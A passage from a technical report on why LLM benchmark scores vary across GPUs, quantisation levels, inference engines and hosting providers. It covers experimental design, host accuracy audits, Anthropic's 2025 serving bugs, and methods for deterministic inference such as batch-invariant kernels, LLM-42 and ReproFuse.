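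Sampling temperature can also shift average scores. In ten runs, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chose greedy decoding to avoid noise would have lowered this model's score by 11 points, far more than any difference between GPUs in these studies.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would give every machine the same questions and run each question many times on each. The evaluator could then describe each result as a sum:

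*result = overall average + question + machine + question × machine + noise*

The question term reflects how hard each question is and cancels out when every machine gets the same questions. The machine term is the shift in average score that the experiment is designed to measure. The question × machine term covers questions that one machine consistently gets right and another consistently gets wrong, as with the fixed differences under greedy decoding. Variation between repeated runs is noise.

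If there are *Q* questions and *R* runs of each, the variance of one machine's average score, leaving out question difficulty, is:

*σ²(machine) + σ²(question × machine) / Q + σ²(noise) / (Q × R)*

More runs reduce only the last part, while more questions reduce the last two. Neither reduces the first part, the machine term, so if it is real, it will remain after the others become small. An analysis of variance can estimate all three parts from the same data.

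*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares a model's ratings of emotions in videos before and after a change of GPU and software, and splits the differences into bias and noise. The difference would be all bias if every new rating were 0.2 higher than the old one, and all noise if half were 0.2 higher and half 0.2 lower. The ratings were highly reproducible, but the GPU and software changed together, so the test could not separate their effects.

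An evaluator who tests one GPU on Monday and another on Tuesday can't distinguish the effect of the GPU from the effect of anything else that changed overnight, such as a software package or the load on a network. Alternating between the machines or randomising the order of the runs over several days is better. The software, the number of GPUs and the batch sizes should stay the same throughout.

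The test should also use several machines with each type of GPU. With only one A100 server and one H100 server, the effect of a faulty or badly configured machine would look like a difference between chips. If a gap appears, repeating part of the test in FP32 would help explain it, since a gap that persists at high precision probably isn't caused by rounding.

An evaluator who only wants to compare two prompts or methods can use a simpler design and run both on the same device for each question. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) did this while spreading its questions over A100 and A6000 GPUs. Any effect of the device then applies to every condition, though it may not affect them all equally. In one experiment, repeated launches disagreed on 3 of 388 questions (0.77%), and the paper drew no conclusion from differences smaller than that.

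### How many runs would it take?

Bjarnason and colleagues give a standard formula for the number of runs needed in each of two conditions:

*n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²*

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the shift to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. For a 1-point shift on SWE-bench Verified, with σ at 1.5 points:

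*n = 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 1)² ≈ 35.3*

The evaluator therefore needs 36 runs on each machine. This number is proportional to the square of σ / Δ, so a benchmark that is four times as noisy needs 16 times as many runs.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per machine for a 1-point shift | Runs per machine for a 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, steadiest agent | 0.7 points | 8 | 2 |
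| SWE-bench Verified, median agent | 1.5 points | 36 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, noisiest agent | 1.8 points | 51 | 13 |
| AIME'24, small reasoning model | 6 points | 566 | 142 |

AIME'24 needs 566 runs per machine, compared with 36 for SWE-bench Verified, but each AIME run has only 30 questions. Across two machines, that comes to about 34,000 AIME answers and 36,000 SWE-bench attempts. The AIME answers take far less compute. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for the 40,000 SWE-bench attempts on their own machines, so the SWE-bench comparison would take roughly 3,000.

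Comparing more machines requires more runs on each one. Five machines make ten pairs, and keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% would raise the number of runs needed per machine for the median agent from 36 to about 60.

Showing that two machines are equivalent is harder than detecting a difference, because a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. Fang and colleagues recommend fixing a tolerance in advance and accepting stability only if the whole confidence interval falls within it. With a 1-point tolerance and two identical machines, the median SWE-bench agent would need about 48 runs on each machine for an 80% chance of passing this test.

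Under greedy decoding with fixed batches, the evaluator's sample size is the number of questions, not the number of runs. If changing the GPU alters 4.8% of results, as it did for LLaDA-1.5 on MBPP, detecting a 1-point shift in the average score takes about 3,800 problems, but MBPP's test set has only 500.

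## How far do quantisation, inference engines and hosting companies shift scores?

A different GPU changes a model's answers more or less at random, so any effect on the average score is hard to detect. Some hosting companies' practices reliably lower the average, such as storing the model's weights in fewer bits, cutting off long answers or garbling the commands the model sends to tools. Some of these effects reduce scores by tens of points, and repeating the test through the same host doesn't remove them.

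### What quantisation does to a model

Quantisation replaces each number in a model with the nearest of a small set of values, usually evenly spaced. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* values, and Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the distance between them as:

*step = (largest number − smallest number) / (2^b − 1)*

Groups of 128 neighbouring weights often share one rounding step. If the weights in a group run from −0.4 to 0.4, the step is about 0.003 with 8 bits, 0.05 with 4 bits and 0.11 with 3 bits. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. If the largest weight were 4.0 instead of 0.4, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.29, and the other weights would be rounded to just three or four values.

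Quantisation methods differ mainly in how they limit this damage. AWQ rescales the most important weights so that they lose less precision, while GPTQ quantises the model layer by layer to keep each layer's output close to the original. A host can quantise only the weights, or also the activations (the intermediate results for each token) and the KV cache (the engine's stored record of earlier tokens).

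### Losses by bit width and model size

Liu and colleagues quantised four reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family and tested them on mathematics, science and programming. The table shows the change from BF16 in average score across five benchmarks, in percentage points. Results with only the weights quantised are for AWQ, and the rest are for a method called FlatQuant.

| What is quantised | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
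|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and KV cache, 8 bits | −0.4 | +0.9 | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Weights only, 4 bits | −1.4 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Weights only, 3 bits | −16.6 | −6.8 | −5.3 | −3.2 |
| Weights, activations and KV cache, 4 bits | −10.3 | −10.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

Changes of about a point are probably noise, since quantising the 7-billion-parameter model to 8 bits seemed to improve it. With 4-bit weights, all four models did slightly worse, which suggests a small real loss. At 3 bits, the loss is clear and is largest for the smallest model.

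The drop in score depends on the quantisation method as well as the number of bits. Liu and colleagues stored the 7-billion-parameter model's KV cache in 4 bits by two methods. The first lowered the score by 1.7 points and the second by 57, because this model's cache contains extreme values that only the first method could handle.

Quantisation also affects models of the same size differently. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME problems, while the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 10. A host that quantises both in the same way would therefore change the gap between their scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that QwQ lost more because its developers trained it by reinforcement learning instead of on another model's answers, but two models are too few to establish that.

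Losses were also larger on harder tasks. With everything in 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points on 120 AIME problems, 1.4 on MATH500 and nothing on GSM8K. The AIME loss is only five problems, so this comparison would be weak evidence alone, but the three tasks ranked the same way in other settings.

### Why long tasks suffer more

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found that 3-bit AWQ lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on MATH500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average answer from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. With 3-bit GPTQ, the score fell only to 71.6%, and answers were about a third longer than the original model's. Milder quantisation hardly changed answer length, as Liu and colleagues had also found.

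In many of the errors, the model reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors, after checking that it agreed with human judgements more than 95% of the time. On the 500 problems, the original model made 72 errors, 19 of them of this type, while the 3-bit AWQ version made 265, 139 of them of this type. Abandoned correct answers therefore account for 120 of the 193 extra errors.

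The quantised model differed most from the original where the original was unsure of the next token. Rounding differences between GPUs also change a model's words at these points, but quantisation pushed the choice towards words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. This bias would explain why quantisation lowers the average score while a change of GPU mostly doesn't.

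To test the explanation, Lotfi and colleagues made 50 such words slightly less probable. On average across six quantised versions of the small model, this shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% and preserved or improved accuracy. Penalising random words had no consistent effect. The extra hesitation therefore caused some errors.

Longer answers also make a model more likely to hit an output limit. *STEPQuant* (2026) describes a Kimi model that keeps a running summary of earlier text. When that summary was stored in 4 bits with simple uniform rounding, the model wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the 65,536-token limit, and solved almost none of the problems.

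Extra training can recover much of the loss. *Right On Q* (2026) reports a method that trains quantised Qwen3 models on text they generated themselves. At 3 bits, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models came within four points of their full-precision averages across nine benchmarks. The gains over other methods were largest on tasks that need long reasoning, where small errors can build up over thousands of tokens.

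Quantisation can also lower scores on long inputs and long answers. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models on documents of up to 128,000 tokens and on tasks that required long written answers. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than a point on average. Three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, and the losses grew with the length of the text when the model had to find facts in it.

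Averages hide large differences between models. With the worst of the 4-bit methods, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on a multilingual search task, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. The two models are almost the same size, so the rule that large models tolerate quantisation well has serious exceptions. Even at 8 bits, one method lowered scores by 1.8 points on a test of writing stories under many constraints.

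None of these experiments measured the effect of quantisation on long agentic tasks. An agent may be more sensitive to quantisation than a model answering short questions because it reads long inputs and writes long outputs, but it can also correct mistakes when a test fails.

### What else the inference engine does

Besides doing the arithmetic, an inference engine prepares the text the model reads, applies the user's settings and turns the model's output into a reply. A mistake in any of these steps can lower a score more than rounding does.

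The chat template turns a conversation into one text, with markers that show where each message starts. A model learns a particular template in training and may do worse with another. Epoch AI lists outdated templates among the reasons hosts get different scores from the same model.

Sampling settings also affect scores. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, received many reports of odd benchmark scores for its K2 Thinking model. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of these reports. Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking models. A top-p of 0.95 limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

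Many models also have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort on the 2025 AIME problems, 32 times through each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports medians of 93.3% for each of six hosts, 80% for Microsoft Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. After Microsoft updated it, Azure also scored 93.3%.

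When a model uses a tool, it writes the tool's name and the request details as text, which the engine converts into structured data. If the engine returns a booking number as a number when the tool requires text, the tool may reject the request even though the model chose the right tool and booking.

Finally, hosts limit the length of inputs and outputs. A model that reasons for 40,000 tokens before answering will score zero on a question if the host stops it at 32,000.

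### Epoch AI's comparison of hosts

Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, with four runs for each. Its script retried failed requests up to three times and counted them as wrong answers if they still failed. Scores differed between hosts for every model, but by more for some models than others.

The widest published spread was for GLM-4.6. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the best of 15 hosts scored around 80% and the worst, Mancer and AtlasCloud, scored below 40%. An average near 80% over four runs of 198 questions would have a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points from chance alone. Chance could therefore explain a gap of 2 or 3 points between two good hosts, but not a gap of 40.

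Much of this gap probably has little to do with the model's reasoning. Epoch AI found that the two lowest-scoring hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and that Mancer also rejected requests that exceeded its rate limit. If failed requests were the only problem, half of all requests would have to fail for a score of 80% to drop to 40%.

Scores also depend on how requests reach the host. Fireworks was among the best hosts when Epoch AI used its API directly, but it returned rate-limit errors and cut-off answers when reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Amazon Bedrock, also reached through OpenRouter, never received the effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed equally well at low, medium and high effort. Some developers report similar effects from the choice of interface. MiniMax found a 23-point difference between its own interface and the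 standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

Epoch AI left errors uncorrected in these results. For its regular benchmark scores, it reruns failed requests until almost none remain, which would bring many hosts' scores closer together. But rerunning doesn't help if a host always stops long answers too early. Several hosts had lower output limits than they advertised, and Epoch AI excluded others whose advertised limits were too low for the model.

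Hosts served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Bugs are common just after a release, until developers fix them. Independent evaluators therefore face the least reliable hosting when people most want their results.

### Measuring hosts against a reference deployment

Comparing hosts shows that some score lower than others, but not what the model should have scored. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index in August to provide a standard for judging endpoints, which are individual hosts' versions of a model. For each model, Artificial Analysis runs a reference deployment on its own machines, using the official weights, the developer's recommended precision and a published recipe.

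Every endpoint and every reference takes the same three tests:

| Test | What it measures | Questions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-500 | Tool calling | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Reasoning on hard academic questions | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Use of about 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 10, raised to 25 in November |

Artificial Analysis divides each of the endpoint's three scores by the reference's score and averages the ratios as a percentage, so 100 means that the endpoint matches the reference. It also calculates a 95% confidence interval that allows for noise in both sets of runs. An endpoint is at parity if the interval includes 100, and below the reference if the whole interval is below 100.

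In the August results, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. An endpoint with only that fault would have an index of about 86, because its tool-calling ratio would be 59% (22 / 37) and the other two ratios would be 100%. The index alone would understate the problem for someone building an agent. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints were at parity, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above the reference.

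The November revision, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), covers 103 endpoints.

| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Range of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

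If all 103 endpoints were equivalent to their references, the test would still place about 2.5% of them, or two or three, below by chance. It placed 24 below, so most of these shifts must be real. Missed losses are more of a concern than false alarms. The interval extends about 4.3 points either way on average, so the test would miss a true loss of 3 points about seven times in ten. An endpoint rated at parity is therefore unlikely to have a large fault but could still have a small one.

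Output limits caused the largest losses. On HLE-250, the GLM-5.3 reference scored 63.6%. An endpoint that capped output at 32,000 tokens scored 24.8%, and one that capped it at 16,384 scored 7.6%. A third endpoint scored 19.6% because the model kept repeating parts of its reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

Two other endpoints, both serving GLM-5.3 Flash, let the model finish but produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same settings. They scored 48.4% and 48.6%, against 55.4% for the reference. Faulty tool calls lowered scores on two of the five Muse Spark Open endpoints, which returned text such as booking IDs as numbers. These two scored about 50% on BFCL-500 instead of 59.1%, but were within 2 points of the reference on the other tests. Artificial Analysis found no cause for one endpoint's lower score.

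Quantisation did much less visible harm. The GLM-5.3 Flash reference uses 8-bit weights, and all three endpoints with 4-bit weights were at parity with it, scoring from 97.2 to 104.2. One 4-bit endpoint for Muse Spark Open was also at parity with a BF16 reference. This fits the laboratory finding that large models usually lose little at 4 bits, although the index could easily miss a loss of a point or two. A 4-bit format does not always mean that the host has altered the model. The developers of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 released much of each model in 4 bits, so the references for those models also use 4-bit weights.

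The losses on HLE-250 do not carry over directly to other benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the subset has a high share of hard questions, and every model runs at its highest reasoning setting. A limit of 32,000 tokens would lower scores less on a test with short answers.

A reference deployment can also have faults. Artificial Analysis had to patch SGLang's tool-call parser for Muse Spark Open. An evaluator who ran the same weights without the patch might have got a lower score and blamed the model.

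### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI released its own set of six tests for hosts, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its Kimi K2.6 model in 2026. Each test checks for particular faults. The company had found widespread differences between its API and those of other hosts, and worried that users would mistake a host's errors for weaknesses of the model.

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required sampling settings |
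| OCRBench | Whether image handling works at all, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the host prepares varied images correctly |
| AIME 2025 | KV cache bugs and quantisation losses that short answers would hide |
| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools when it should, and in the right format |
| SWE-bench | Performance on whole programming tasks |

A host must pass pre-verification before taking the other tests. For tool calls, the verifier compares the host's decisions with those of Moonshot's API and calculates an F1 score, which falls when the host makes extra calls or misses some. Moonshot has not released the SWE-bench test because it depends on a sandbox.

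The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. A hosting company can afford that, but it is expensive for a user who wants to check several hosts every week. Moonshot says it will maintain a public leaderboard of hosts, and it gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release.

The AIME test allows 98,304 tokens per answer and averages 32 runs, so it should expose an output limit or a serious fault in the KV cache. It may be less sensitive to mild quantisation, because Kimi K2.6 scores 98.4% on these problems through Moonshot's API, and quantisation tends to lower scores least on problems that are easy for the model.

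Moonshot uses its own API as the standard, while Artificial Analysis runs the weights itself. Moonshot should know best how to serve its model, but any fault in its API would become part of the standard.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Developers sometimes introduce faults when serving their own models. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three overlapping bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

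The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users had persistently poor results while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

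The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, producing Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code. The third bug, in a compiler, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, first mentions Opus 3 on 12 September, more than two weeks after the fault began.

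Anthropic's regular benchmarks did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging over all requests also shrinks a bug's effect on the score. If a bug lowers the success rate by 20 points on 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by 0.16 points. If it affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 3.2 points, which on many benchmarks is still too small to distinguish from noise in a single run.

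The bugs almost always made answers worse, so an evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 on 31 August would have measured a slightly weaker service than one who tested it in July, even though the model name was the same. The effect also varied by host. At its peak, the routing bug affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and almost none on Google Cloud.

Anthropic has since begun continuous quality tests on the systems that serve its users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later decline in quality to three changes in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic had corrected all three by 20 April 2026. The API was unaffected, so a benchmark that used another agent program would not have detected the decline.

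### A compiler that changed the answer

The bug in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPUs, is the closest parallel to the flags that change the output of ordinary programs. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that processes them works natively in FP32. The flag xla_allow_excess_precision, on by default, lets the compiler use FP32 for some operations even if the program specifies BF16.

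Using extra precision for only some operations can cause errors. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.7010, which BF16 rounds to 0.6992. One operation finds the highest probability in FP32, and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high. The second operation then removes the most probable token, because 0.6992 is less than 0.7010.

This example is simplified, but Anthropic's system did sometimes drop the most probable token because of such a mismatch. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that tokens occasionally went missing at temperature 0 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

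The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To pick a token quickly, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable ones. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

The bug also appeared and disappeared with apparently irrelevant changes, such as which operations ran before or after the faulty one, or whether debugging tools were on. Link order and unused environment variables similarly affect the speed of ordinary programs, but the changes that affected this bug could also change the answer.

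InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and thought Anthropic relied too heavily on broader evaluations. His criticism has some merit for this bug, because directly comparing the approximate method with an exact one, over a range of batch sizes, could have exposed errors that a benchmark average would hide. That comparison would not have caught the routing bug, because the code that chose the tokens was working normally in that case.

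Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more of the calculation to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It warned that the correction could slightly change which tokens pass the top-p threshold, so some users might need to retune that setting.

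## Can a model's output be made identical on every machine?

Even when a host serves a model without faults, rounding changes its answers from one machine to another, and on a single machine as the load varies. Engineers can remove these differences by making every machine add the same numbers in the same order and round them in the same way. This gets harder as more kinds of machine have to agree. Common inference engines can already give the same answer on one machine under any load, though they run more slowly when they do. For small models, getting identical answers on different Nvidia GPUs is nearly achievable. Cooper and colleagues call agreement between chips from different makers an open problem.

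### One machine under any load

Thinking Machines used batch-invariant GPU kernels to make all 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman identical. A language model computes long sums in three kinds of operation, and each needs its own way of fixing the order:

- **Normalisation** rescales the list of numbers that represents each token. One GPU core computes the whole sum for a token, even when this leaves other cores idle.
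- **Matrix multiplication** uses one block size and one type of tensor-core instruction for every batch, and never splits a sum between cores. This costs about 20% of the speed of Nvidia's standard library.
- **Attention** involves sums over all earlier tokens, which are too long to leave unsplit. The solution is to fix the size of the pieces instead of their number. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and two of 500 under another. The batch-invariant version always cuts after every 256 tokens, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

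In a speed test with Qwen3-8B, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with better attention code took 42.

vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode that users turn on with a single setting. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta. It supports Nvidia GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel chips, and its developers have tested it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. When several GPUs share a layer, it adds their partial sums in a fixed order, though not yet for some unusual layer sizes. The developers warn that it may be slower but give no figure.

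The mode works better for some models than for others. *Vosti* reports tests on an Nvidia H200 that computed the scores of all possible next tokens twice, under different conditions, and checked whether every bit matched. The table shows how many comparisons matched in vLLM with FlashAttention 3, a widely used attention program.

| What differed between the two runs | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B, batch-invariant | Gemma3-4B, ordinary | Gemma3-4B, batch-invariant |
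|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 177 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| Size of the parts in which the engine read the prompt | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Whether the model wrote the text or read it as a prompt | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Whether the engine reused work from an earlier prompt | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

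Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models. Some of its layers look only at recent tokens, and the attention program decides how to process those layers based on the longest text in the batch. A long request in the same batch can therefore change the order in which numbers are added. The resulting difference in the last bits usually doesn't change the chosen word, but evaluators who need identical answers should first test the mode on their model.

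The Vosti engine fixes all its GPU kernels in advance. A computer-checked proof shows that neither scheduling nor stored work can alter a request's numbers, assuming, among other things, that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than ordinary vLLM.

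It is unclear how much determinism has to slow a model down. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its ordinary mode. The batch-invariant matrix multiplication they tested reached at most 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for Nvidia's library. However, DeepSeek claims that its batch-invariant GPU kernels for DeepSeek-V4 have minimal overhead, as Cankaya (2026) notes in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Much of the slowdown may therefore come from unoptimised kernels.

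### Checking fast answers against a fixed replay

Gond and colleagues think batch-invariant GPU kernels are stricter than necessary. A change in batch size rarely changes the next token, and most GPU kernels add in the same order whenever their inputs have the same size. Their system, LLM-42, uses both facts:

1. The engine generates a set number of tokens, say 64, at full speed and in whatever batch is convenient.
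2. It runs the model over those tokens again, in a pass that always has the same size and therefore the same order of addition.
3. If the replay chooses the same 64 tokens, the server sends them to the user.
4. If the replay first disagrees at the 40th token, the engine keeps the first 39, takes the replay's choice for the 40th, discards the rest and continues from there.

The engine also replaces its stored record of those tokens with the replay's version, since small differences in the original could affect later tokens. The replay takes little time because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one.

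Checking more tokens at a time wastes more work whenever a check finds a disagreement. In one test, the engine recomputed 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256. But short checks use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together.

Gond and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on H100s with eight workloads of 4,096 requests each. When every request needed a deterministic answer, the engine recomputed less than 2.5% of tokens in seven workloads and 11% in the eighth. It was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, where it was 6% slower.

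LLM-42 has a bigger advantage when few requests need determinism. With one such request among 11, it generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode and 931 without determinism. This matters to a company that runs tests on the same servers as its customers' requests, but less to an evaluator whose requests all need determinism. LLM-42 cannot yet reuse stored computation from earlier turns of a conversation, which would slow down an agent that resends a growing history at every step.

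### Recording the conditions instead

An evaluator can also leave the inference engine unchanged and record everything that affects its arithmetic. Cankaya ran unmodified vLLM and found that repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same GPU model, software versions, model weights, division of work between GPUs and batch size. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Two A100s from different cloud companies gave identical results, so individual chips of the same type seem interchangeable.

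The exception was a GPU kernel, used for certain quantised models, that adds partial results in the order they arrive. Random timing therefore causes some variation, though not in the ordinary models that Thinking Machines examined.

Software versions can also change a model's internal numbers. Upgrading CUDA, Nvidia's software for GPU computing, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed one model's numbers by 1% to 5% on an A100, while upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. To reproduce an answer later, an evaluator would need the exact software versions and the batch size at every step, which hosts do not normally disclose.

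### Different GPUs from one maker

None of these methods makes an A100 and an H100 produce identical output. One approach is to shrink the rounding differences until they rarely change a word. LayerCast, developed by Yuan and colleagues, does this by storing a model's weights in BF16 but calculating in FP32. It makes a temporary FP32 copy of each layer's weights just before each matrix multiplication. This takes 34% less memory than keeping the whole model in FP32, and answers diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

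LayerCast does not guarantee identical output on every GPU, because Nvidia's library still adds numbers in a different order on each one. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications through LayerCast on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and none gave identical results on all three. When the results from two GPUs differed, 88% to 99% of the numbers were different, though by less than five millionths of the typical size of the output. Differences that small rarely change a word, but they occasionally do in long answers.

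Cooper and colleagues designed ReproFuse to make the results identical instead of merely close. It replaces the GPU kernels for a model's linear layers, the matrix multiplications that use its learned weights, and follows four rules:

1. **Use only standard arithmetic.** ReproFuse avoids tensor cores, whose rounding Nvidia does not specify. It uses the fused multiply-add instruction of the GPU's ordinary cores, for which the IEEE 754 standard defines every bit of the result. Turning off the faster TF32 format in PyTorch isn't enough, because that setting does not reach GPU kernels written in the Triton language. When the researchers left out Triton's own precision option, all nine of their test multiplications went back to TF32.
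2. **Do not tune on the machine.** The settings depend only on the size of the matrices, not on which option runs fastest on a particular GPU. For layer sizes from real models, this made multiplications 1.4% slower in the median case and 22% slower in the worst.
3. **Split sums in a fixed way.** The number of pieces depends only on the length of the sum, and a second GPU kernel adds the pieces in a set order. Splitting is worth keeping, since it made five of six typical multiplications 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast.
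4. **Ignore the batch size.** The settings are the same for any batch of up to 64 requests when the model is writing. At a batch size of 32, retuning would make the multiplications 2% to 9% faster on the A100 and H100. A 65th request brings in different settings and changes the results.

With ReproFuse, all seven multiplications gave identical results on the three GPUs. Cooper and colleagues then ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, every answer was the same on all three GPUs. In the remaining combination, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, one problem (0.08%) diverged, compared with 0.23% under LayerCast.

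The researchers traced that difference to the attention step in the model's first layer, which ReproFuse does not replace. The step's output on the H100 differed from its output on the other GPUs by about 0.00000006. The difference grew through the later layers until two candidate tokens were exactly tied on the H100, while one was slightly ahead on the A100 and L40S. The H100 therefore chose a different token, but the final answer to the problem was the same.

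Agreement with the H100 is less secure than the near-perfect score suggests. The gap between the two leading tokens was identical to the last bit on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of positions, but the H100 matched them at only 9.6%. The words still matched because the differences in the gap were tiny, with a median of about 0.000008 nats. By the earlier estimate of how often near-ties occur, a difference of that size would make about 0.8% of 20,000-token answers diverge. A complete solution would also have to keep the order of addition in attention and normalisation the same on every GPU.

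### What ReproFuse costs

ReproFuse was faster than LayerCast in all 36 combinations of GPU, model and benchmark. It was 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. When a model generates text, the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. LayerCast's multiplications read the FP32 copy of the weights, while ReproFuse reads the BF16 weights and converts them inside the GPU's cores, so it fetches half as much data.

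ReproFuse compares much less favourably with normal inference. Its matrix multiplications took 2.4 times as long as TF32 on tensor cores at sizes typical of generating text, and 5.6 times as long at sizes typical of processing a prompt. Ordinary BF16 inference also uses tensor cores and usually runs faster than TF32, so the slowdown compared with BF16 is probably at least as large. These figures cover only the matrix multiplications, and the effect on a whole answer depends on how much time the model spends on other work.

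Without tensor cores, an expensive GPU also loses much of its speed advantage. On four of the five layer types in Llama-3.2-3B, the L40S matched or beat the H100. An evaluator would get more value from ReproFuse by running it on cheaper GPUs, or by using it only to check a small set of answers.

### When the prompt is different

Identical arithmetic can still produce different outputs if the model receives different text. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, the changing date in Llama-3.2's prompt caused up to 37.6% of prompts to appear to diverge between GPUs. The date affected ReproFuse as well as ordinary BF16. Repeated runs on one GPU also seemed to diverge, which could be mistaken for an effect of batch size.

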